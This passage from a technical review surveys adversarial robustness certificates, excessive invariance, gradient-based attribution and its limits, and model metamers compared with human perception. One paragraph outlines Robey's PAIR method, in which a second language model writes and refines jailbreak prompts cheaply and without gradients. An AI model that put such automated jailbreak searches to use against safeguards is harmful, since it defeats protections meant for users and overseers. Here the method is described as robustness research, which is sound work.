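where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof works because moving the centre of the noise by a short distance can only slightly change how often the noisy copies land in any region. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the formula gives the distance at which even that boundary would change the majority.

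On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to go from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values to change by 8 each on a scale of 0 to 255.

The certificate applies to g, not f. It holds only with a chosen high probability because it depends on estimated probabilities, and it covers only the label, not the probabilities behind it. The method can also fail to certify an image that no small change would affect. Exact methods avoid this, but in 2019 they worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations.

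### Changing the content and keeping the output

Even a perfect certificate doesn't establish that the model should be invariant throughout the ball. The ball can include changes that the model should respond to and leave out changes that it should ignore. Erasing part of an 8 to leave a 3 may change only about 25 pixels, while moving a digit a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values by a large amount and puts the image far outside a small ball.

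Jacobsen and colleagues based their 2018 work on this distinction, dividing errors into oversensitivity and excessive invariance. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog as a cat. The error is oversensitivity if someone made the picture by slightly altering a dog photograph that the classifier got right, because the label changed although the content did not. It is excessive invariance if someone started with a cat photograph and altered it until it showed a dog, because the label stayed the same when the content changed. A search for label changes near the dog photograph can find the first kind of error but does not test for the second.

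To look for it, they needed to change an image's content without affecting the scores. They built a classifier F entirely from reversible layers, which discard nothing. It converts an image of d numbers into another d numbers. The first group, z_s, contains the category scores, and the rest, z_n, play no part in the classification. The researchers took z_s from one image and z_n from another, then ran the network backwards:

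x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image has exactly the same scores as the first image, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like the second. The researchers used this method to make their set of images with identical probabilities.

Neither the reversible network's unusual design nor a lack of data explains the failure. The network was about as accurate as a common one, with an ImageNet error of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18, and the researchers found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet with 152 layers. They could not run that network backwards, so they adjusted images over 3,000 gradient steps until its scores for them approximately matched its scores for a different image. To test the effect of more data, they used an artificial task with two spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. A reversible network reached 100% accuracy after seeing 500,000 points, but the researchers could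 still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

They attributed much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability for the correct category. Let I(y; z) be the mutual information between the label y and some numbers z, that is, how much z reveals about y. Because the network is reversible,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

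Cross-entropy rewards only the first term on the right. Once the scores predict the training labels, the loss does not push the network to use further evidence about the category, and that evidence can remain in z_n. A separate classifier using only z_n from the MNIST network had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the actual scores, so z_n contained a second, nearly complete description of each digit that the network did not use.

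The alternative loss adds an opposing classifier that is trained to predict the category from z_n, while the main network is trained to prevent this. With this loss, swapping z_n changed a digit's style but not its identity. However, a classifier of the same kind as the opponent could still predict the category from z_n with an error of 27.7%, compared with about 90% for random guessing. So z_n still contained much of the information that the method was supposed to remove, whereas the accompanying theorem assumes that none is left.

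A harder test used a planted shortcut, a single pixel whose position revealed the category during training. When the researchers removed it from the test images, the reversible network's error was 57.1% with cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. When they used background textures as the shortcut, the figures were 73.7% and 60.0%. The new loss lowered the error in both cases, which supports the diagnosis, but the errors remained large.

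### How robustness can increase excessive invariance

These experiments put no limit on the size of a change, so they do not show how excessive invariance relates to robustness against changes of bounded size. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that training for such robustness can make excessive invariance worse. The extreme case is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label, so that no change can alter its prediction.

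A nearly perfect classifier can have a similar flaw. The 2019 paper uses spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions and a classifier that measures a point's length using all but ten coordinates. For a typical point on the inner sphere, those ten coordinates have a combined length of about 0.14. Stretching them to 0.84 moves the point to the outer sphere, which changes its correct label but not the classifier's output. Searching along the inner sphere for changes in the classifier's label doesn't reveal the flaw, because the classifier never measures a point there as long enough to cross the boundary. On the outer sphere, only a search for changes in the classifier's label finds the flaw.

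In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general argument. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer. Pixel distance doesn't match meaning, so some harmless changes are larger than ε*. Suppose ε* is 2 and a harmless shift of the picture has size 5. Training the model to keep its label within a radius below 2 doesn't cover the shift. Raising the radius to 5 does, but it also requires the model to keep its label for some changes that alter the correct answer.

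This limit applies to the training objective, not to all classifiers, since a model that is always right makes neither mistake. One remedy would be a distance that always places images of the same category closer together than images of different categories. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could store one example of each category and label every new image correctly by its nearest example.

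They tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only vision benchmark on which models had become robust to fairly large changes. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 digits. When the limit was 0.4, that number rose to 37.

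The table reports two measures for four models: an undefended network, two published defences called ABS and Binary-ABS, and a network adversarially trained with PGD at ε = 0.3. The first measure is how often the model keeps the original label under a search for the worst change. The second is how often it agrees with people on images whose meaning has changed.

| Limit per pixel | Measure | Undefended | ABS | Binary-ABS | PGD training |
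|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Keeps original label | 0% | 8% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.3 | Agrees with people | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | Keeps original label | 0% | 0% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.4 | Agrees with people | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

The samples are small, but all three defences did worse than the undefended network on the second measure.

A certified model had the same problem. Its developers had proved that it gives the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples, it matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63%. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and the model agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof is correct about the model's output, but it counts the original label as right even where people see a different digit.

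Tramèr and colleagues explain that such a model can do well on ordinary test images by using features that predict the category in a tidy dataset but do not define it. In their artificial task, the correct label is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the training and test data. A model that uses only x₂ is accurate and keeps its label under any change smaller than 1, although a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the correct answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly reliable indicator of an 8, and small changes hardly affect it.

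### Smaller balls and other sets of changes

One reply is that the radii on MNIST were too large. In photographs, the usual radii are further from the point where meaning changes. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph took an ℓ₂ change of 19, about six times the largest radius Cohen and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 per pixel can fool people, while the usual limit is 8/255. Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from MNIST, and extending it to photographs is partly a prediction about models with much larger radii. Even in photographs, though, a small ℓ₂ change can cover a small object, and a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category.

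Small radii did not remove the problem on MNIST either. Models trained with a limit of only 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than an undefended network. Models trained with a limit of 0.2 were worse than the undefended network on changes of 0.3 and above, so the invariance extended beyond the range of changes for which training had encouraged it. Robustness extended much less, falling from 92% to 7% in the table. Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training improved agreement with people, but at large radii the models still did worse than the undefended one. These results concern final labels. Adversarial training can have the opposite effect on internal representations, making it harder to find images from different categories that share a representation.

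Another option is to give every image its own radius. In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a single radius may be too large for one image and too small for another. A radius just below ε* would avoid requiring the same label for images with different meanings. But finding ε* requires knowing where the correct answer changes, and large harmless changes would still lie outside the ball. Certificates can also cover regions that are longer in some directions than in others, using extensions of smoothing described in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

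Robey replaces the ball altogether. Suppose a function G(x, δ) turns a photograph x into the same scene under different conditions, with δ controlling, for example, the amount of snow. Model-based robust training solves

min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(G(x, δ), y; w) ],

where w stands for the network's weights and Δ is the set of allowed conditions. The algorithm still searches for the worst case, but among snowy or dark versions of the photograph instead of among all small pixel changes. The resulting image may be very far from the original in pixel distance. For a rotation, G is a known formula. For weather or lighting, a generative network learns it from example images.

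On tasks with difficult contrast and brightness, this training improved accuracy by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points over networks trained against norm-bounded changes. On traffic signs, it gained up to 15 points in snow heavier than any in the training images. These gains are evidence that pixel balls leave out changes that matter in practice. However, someone still has to decide which conditions to model, so the method again depends partly on a tester's imagination. It also assumes that G preserves the correct answer, which fails if the snow covers the sign.

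Robustness remains unsolved even against changes of limited size. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46% accuracy under attack in 2017. The best model in Robey's comparison reached 70.7% against a stronger set of attacks. More recent work on invariance, such as Inv-Entropy (2025) and DECAF (2026), often starts from changes defined by their meaning rather than their size.

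Choosing a ball is even harder for language models, because a user can write any prompt and changing one word may reverse its meaning. Robey studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. One of his methods, PAIR, uses a second language model to write and revise such prompts and needs no gradients. A successful search took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents. PAIR doesn't limit how far a prompt can change, so a classifier has to judge whether each response counts as a failure.

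## Reading sensitivity from gradients

A gradient shows how an output responds to a small change in each input coordinate, without requiring a choice of edit or radius. Estimating the same numbers by trial would mean changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image separately and running the classifier after every change. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies derivatives during training, applies the chain rule backwards through the layers and finds all of them in one pass, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Apart from rounding error, the result is exact wherever the network is differentiable.

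The gradient also covers combinations of changes. For a small change v,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · v,

so it predicts the effect of every sufficiently small edit, including edits that no tester has thought of. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a test based on the gradient can always distinguish a feature with a negligible effect from one with a clear effect, provided the changes are small enough. How small they must be varies between networks. The method needs access to the model's internals, and a developer can deliberately build a model whose gradients mislead.

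### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. The simplest map is the gradient itself. On a photograph, it highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score for a given category. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this approach to Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013).

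A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's current value. In a linear model that computes w · x, the gradient is w for every input, while the products wᵢxᵢ add up to the output. If wᵢ = 5 and xᵢ = 0, the feature scores 5 on the gradient map and 0 on the gradient-times-input map. It contributes nothing to the output, but changing it would change the output. A blank area in a gradient-times-input map may therefore mean only that the image is black there.

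Both maps can miss a feature that the output depends on. Take f(x) = min(1, x) at x = 2. The function is flat there, so the gradient is 0, and so is the input times the gradient, 2 × 0. Yet setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can't show whether a large one would matter. The gradient also shrinks when a classifier's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. For a probability p from the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the slope is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

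Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance travelled in each coordinate:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

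For min(1, x) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients gives x credit for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1. The score depends on the baseline. It is 2 for a baseline of −1, 0.5 for a baseline of 0.5, and 0 for any baseline of 1 or more. None of these scores shows that the output would stay at 1 if x rose from 2 to 3.

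A feature that matters can also get a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Another approach starts at the baseline, switches the features to their input values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. This average, called the Shapley value, is 0.5 for each feature here and is the basis of the widely used method SHAP. The researchers call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

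Features that have the same value in the input and the baseline get a score of zero, whatever the model does with them. With a black baseline, an animal's black pupils would score zero even if the classifier used them to recognise it. The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also satisfy completeness, though they may treat interchangeable features differently. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. They give four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

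Even so, integrated gradients has exposed an unwanted invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. Inspecting the architecture confirmed the cause, a design flaw that made all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contribute identically.

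### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

A gradient describes one output. For a layer with thousands of outputs, the singular value decomposition summarises all the gradients together by writing the Jacobian as

J = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the columns of U are the corresponding directions in the output space. The diagonal of Σ lists the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give how far the output moves per unit of a small step along each input direction. The layer responds to directions with large singular values and, to first order, ignores those with singular values near zero. The columns of V are also eigenvectors of the pullback metric JᵀJ, with eigenvalues σᵢ².

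The cylinder function from the first section shows how the answer depends on the layer. At (3, 4, 0), the Jacobian of the hidden layer (x₁², x₂²) has rows (6, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0). Its singular values are 8 along x₂, 6 along x₁ and 0 along x₃. The Jacobian of the final output has one row, (6, 8, 0), and one singular value, 10. A small step along (−4, 3, 0)/5 moves the hidden representation about 6.8 times as far, but its two values change by opposite amounts, so their sum, the output, stays the same to first order.

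For a 224-by-224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries. To avoid storing it, researchers use power iteration. They start with random noise, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale the result and repeat. Each round strengthens the direction with the largest singular value relative to the others, and the products require only derivative calculations.

A few such directions are enough only if the singular values fall quickly. Bond and colleagues measured how much of the total squared sensitivity the 20 strongest directions account for in the internal features of vision transformers. The share was about 96% in a model that estimates depth from photographs, but 33% for the vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise an image. Treating the remaining directions as ignored in DINOv2's case would leave out about two-thirds of the squared sensitivity.

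### Testing the directions on people

If a network's sensitivity to distortions matches people's, people should easily notice the distortions it responds to most and struggle to notice those it responds to least. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested this on six photographs in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. For a given layer, they computed the "eigendistortions", the distortions with the largest and smallest singular values. The model predicts that a distortion's visibility threshold is inversely proportional to its singular value. Observers saw the original and distorted photographs one after the other and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion strength at which they were right 75% of the time.

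In a test with ten observers, the early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, predicted human sensitivity better than the deeper layers. The distortions that the deeper layers responded to least were generally easier for people to see. The researchers suggest that training or the architecture may have made the network too invariant. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so it must have null directions, and the search returns only one of them.

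A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models trained on human ratings of distorted images. A convolutional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 with held-out ratings. A model of early visual processing with 12 parameters reached 0.82, but its eigendistortions predicted human thresholds much better than the network's did. A reduced version of that model also beat the network on the eigendistortion test, although its correlation with the ratings was 0.74. The test used a small sample of photographs, but it showed a difference between the models that the held-out ratings had not.

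Eigendistortions don't help when two models share the same extreme directions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, instead look for the pair of distortions on which a set of models disagrees most. For model A, let d_A(ε) = ‖J_A ε‖ be its sensitivity to distortion ε. The principal distortions ε₁ and ε₂ maximise the variance, across models, of

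log(d_A(ε₁) / d_A(ε₂)).

If one model is ten times as sensitive to ε₁ as to ε₂ and another is the reverse, the logarithms of their sensitivity ratios are 2.3 and −2.3. Doubling a model's sensitivity to everything leaves its ratio unchanged, so the method finds differences in relative sensitivity and can't show that a model ignores either distortion outright. When people have to judge the distortions, this method gives them fewer, because it needs only two per photograph for any number of models, whereas testing eigendistortions needs two for every model.

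Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast areas, while the later ResNet50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. This difference remained after training on images with altered textures. Adversarial training had a larger effect. When Feather and colleagues included adversarially trained versions of both networks, the principal distortions separated the models by training instead of architecture. Most layers of the standard models were more sensitive to noise-like patterns, while most layers of the adversarially trained models were more sensitive to smooth colour changes and shading around edges. The researchers compared principal distortions with human vision only by looking at the images themselves, and they caution that the sensitivities are guaranteed only for infinitesimally small changes to each photograph.

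### Sanity checks for attribution maps

An attribution map that stays the same when the model's weights change cannot show what those weights ignore. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

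Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every layer had random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

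The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

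Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier workshop paper on the first test. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any network, so the maps from any two networks automatically agree there. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels, the rank correlation of absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly the same as when one digit is multiplied by two sets of random numbers. They claimed only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

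The verdict on guided backpropagation is also disputed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when an image contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence that the method ignores the weights. They built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights, at least in simple tasks like these.

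In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question using the first test to rank methods. Pure noise would score very well, because two noisy maps never look alike. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, nothing above them can, so the feature's score should stay at zero. In occlusion tests, guided backpropagation predicted changes in the output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. But the argument about lower layers applies only while those layers keep their trained weights, so it does not explain why guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a completely random network.

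### The impossibility theorems

A map can depend on the model and still fail to show what the model ignores near a given input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this limit for every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

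The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood under study. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any specified way near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

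Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x, such as "flat" and "rising", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each for the model on which the user's rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

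Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The case of one feature shows why. Completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), so it depends only on the output at two points. With x = 2 and baseline 0:

| Function | Behaviour near x = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) | Flat | 1 |
| x/2 | Rising | 1 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | Falling | 1 |
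| 1 everywhere | Flat | 0 |

The first three functions have the same score but behave differently near 2. The first and last are identical near 2 but have different scores. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete, and it doesn't apply when the user knows the model is simple, such as linear. It concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tried to predict from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost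 every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, so they are weak evidence about scores summed over whole regions.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a partial defence, arguing that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as its baseline and path. They propose a checklist for reporting these choices. On this view, integrated gradients correctly divides up the difference between two outputs, and the mistake is to read the result as a description of the model's behaviour near x, so a user who wants to know about that behaviour still has no answer.

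Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model repeatedly on nearby inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. Equally accurate models can rely on such features to different degrees. For example, if one model uses a patient's weight in kilograms and another uses it in pounds, their gradients will disagree even though each is right about its own model. The paper also gives a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

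### Gradients in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient describes the effect of changing these numbers slightly, but no actual text corresponds to moving "not" a hundredth of the way towards "now". People edit text by deleting or replacing whole words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of a stated set of edits within a stated tolerance, and concludes that gradient methods fail this requirement because they measure responses to much smaller changes.

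Gradient attributions can still be more informative than those based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. *ICE* (2026) compared the two in seven models and six languages. For LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention scored 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7% against 80.4%. The scores also depended on how the test altered the text.

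Such tests usually keep or remove tokens according to their attribution scores and measure the change in the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method may do well simply because its scores leave more of the text in place. The paper proposes comparing methods while keeping the same expected amount of text.

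## Searching for different inputs that the model represents alike

To synthesize an input that a network represents like a given one, the investigator records the network's representation of the original input at some layer, then starts from noise or a different input and adjusts it until the representations match. If the match is exact, the network has discarded the whole difference between the two inputs by that layer. Synthesis does not require the investigator to guess in advance what the network ignores, as hand edits do. It can also find large changes, whereas bounded searches stay within a fixed distance of the original input and gradients describe only very small steps.

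A single pair of inputs with exactly the same representation can prove excessive invariance, for example if people see a dog in one image and a cat in the other. The method needs derivatives of the network but not labels or a classifier, so it also works on models that only produce representations.

### Matching a representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the method to image networks. Let Φ(x) be the representation of image x at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ the representation of the reference image. The search looks for the image that minimises

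‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the matching loss, which is 0 for a perfect match. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the algorithm computes the image's representation, finds the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the expression. The network's weights stay fixed. Each change also includes 90% of the previous one, which keeps the search moving in a consistent direction. After a few hundred steps, the algorithm cuts the step size tenfold and continues until the image stops changing much.

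Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this search for 100 photographs at each of 20 stages of a network closely modelled on AlexNet. The remaining error rarely exceeded 20% of the average distance between the representations of different photographs, and it averaged 8.5% at the last stage, a list of 1,000 category scores. Matches for the earliest stages were almost copies of the photograph, and matches for later convolutional layers were fuzzier. Matches for stages near the end of the network contained similar parts in different arrangements. Some matches for a photograph of a flamingo showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

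A weaker penalty reduced the error at the last stage to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural, so the penalty was partly why the flamingos were recognisable.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn representations back into images. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities, so those probabilities retain more about the image than its category. A trained inverse normally returns one image for each representation, whereas repeated searches starting from different noise can return several. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five clearly different images that match the same 1,000 scores.

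### Checking the match

A search can stop before it reaches a match. In the first section's example, the hidden layer computes (x₁², x₂²), so the input (3, 4, 0) has the hidden representation (9, 16). To match it, one can minimise

(x₁² − 9)² + (x₂² − 16)².

Small gradient steps from (1, 1, 7) lead to (3, 4, 7), which is an exact match. From (1, 0, 7), the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, so x₂ stays at 0 and the search stops at (3, 0, 7), where the representation is (9, 0). An investigator who didn't check the match would wrongly conclude that the layer ignores the difference between x₂ = 4 and x₂ = 0.

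Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) called such synthetic matches model metamers in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. The term comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look the same colour.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its representation had to be much closer to the target than the representations of randomly paired natural inputs are to each other. This had to hold for two kinds of correlation and for the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the size of the representation with the size of the remaining error. A representation with the right pattern at twice the strength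 would pass on correlation alone. Second, the model had to put the metamer in the same category as the original. For models trained without category labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top.

The first check is lenient, since a match can be far better than chance and still be inexact. However, the correlations were generally close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

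### Testing metamers on people

If a network ignores what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should put its metamers in the same category as the originals. Feather and colleagues asked participants to name the category instead of judging whether two images looked identical, because people can notice many differences that don't affect an object's category, and training a network only to categorise doesn't require it to preserve them. The researchers also didn't penalise unnatural images when generating the metamers, because doing so would hide the differences they wanted to measure.

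In the first visual experiment, 22 people saw natural images and metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet, and chose one of 16 categories for each. A second experiment, with 21 people, used five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognized metamers from late layers less often than those from early layers, and their accuracy for the late layers was close to chance (1 in 16). The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the originals. People's wrong answers for the late layers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not consistently resemble some other object.

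An experiment on hearing had a similar result. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and 20 listeners did the same task, choosing from a list of 793 words. The listeners recognized far fewer words in metamers generated from the late layers, which sounded like noise.

People could also hardly recognise late-layer metamers from four networks that were trained, without labels, to represent different versions of the same image similarly. Learning from category labels therefore did not explain the problem. Reliance on texture over shape did not explain it either, since training on images with altered textures did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

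People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models significantly more often than those from standard models, while training on random changes of the same size had no such effect. Adversarial training also made metamers from most auditory models more recognisable, especially when it altered an internal representation of the sound's frequencies instead of the raw waveform. Even so, people never recognised late-layer metamers as well as natural images or sounds.

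Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training increased excessive invariance on MNIST. They altered digits within a fixed limit and examined the models' final labels. Feather and colleagues instead started from noise, put no limit on the changes, and matched whole representations.

Robustness itself does not seem to produce the benefit. Across 26 vision models, robustness correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised the final-layer metamers, but this mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters and noise based on the primate visual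 cortex. People recognised metamers from the blurring model much more often, mainly at the intermediate layers.

The test can rule out a model as an account of human recognition, but passing it proves little. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass, since its only metamers would be the originals. The test also starts from the model's invariances, so it cannot find differences that people ignore but the model represents.

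In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) started from a natural image and changed it step by step along directions defined by a network's features, using people's answers to find how large a change had to be before they could see it. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet50 because earlier work had found its metamers closest to human perception. People were less sensitive to changes in features from an early layer than from a late one, and the researchers concluded that the network's early processing was less well aligned with human vision. This is compatible with the 2023 results. Metamers from early layers are easy to recognise because those layers preserve nearly everything, including details that people do not notice.

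### Invariances peculiar to one model

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to other models. Other models trained on the same task generally failed to classify late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of vision models and 144 layers of auditory models, the metamers that other models could classify were largely those that people could recognise. Many of the invariances therefore seem peculiar to one network rather than necessary for the task. Metamers from adversarially trained models were easier for other models to classify, which suggests that this training removes some of the peculiar invariances.

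Each person's brain may also have invariances that other brains do not share. Nobody can test this by synthesizing inputs, because the search needs access to the system's internal responses and parameters. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture reduced such invariances in models, so a recognition system can work with fewer of them. This weakens the objection but does not establish that people have no such invariances.

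In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a metamer for several models at once could vary only in ways that all of them ignore. Their algorithm takes ten steps towards matching one model's representation, switches to the next model, and repeats the cycle 4,000 times. They tested layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

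At the 80% mark, metamers from a single network were again hard to recognise. Those from a group of four convolutional networks, including AlexNet, remained recognisable, as did those from a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks. About 25 other models averaged about 42% accuracy on the late-layer metamers, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments.

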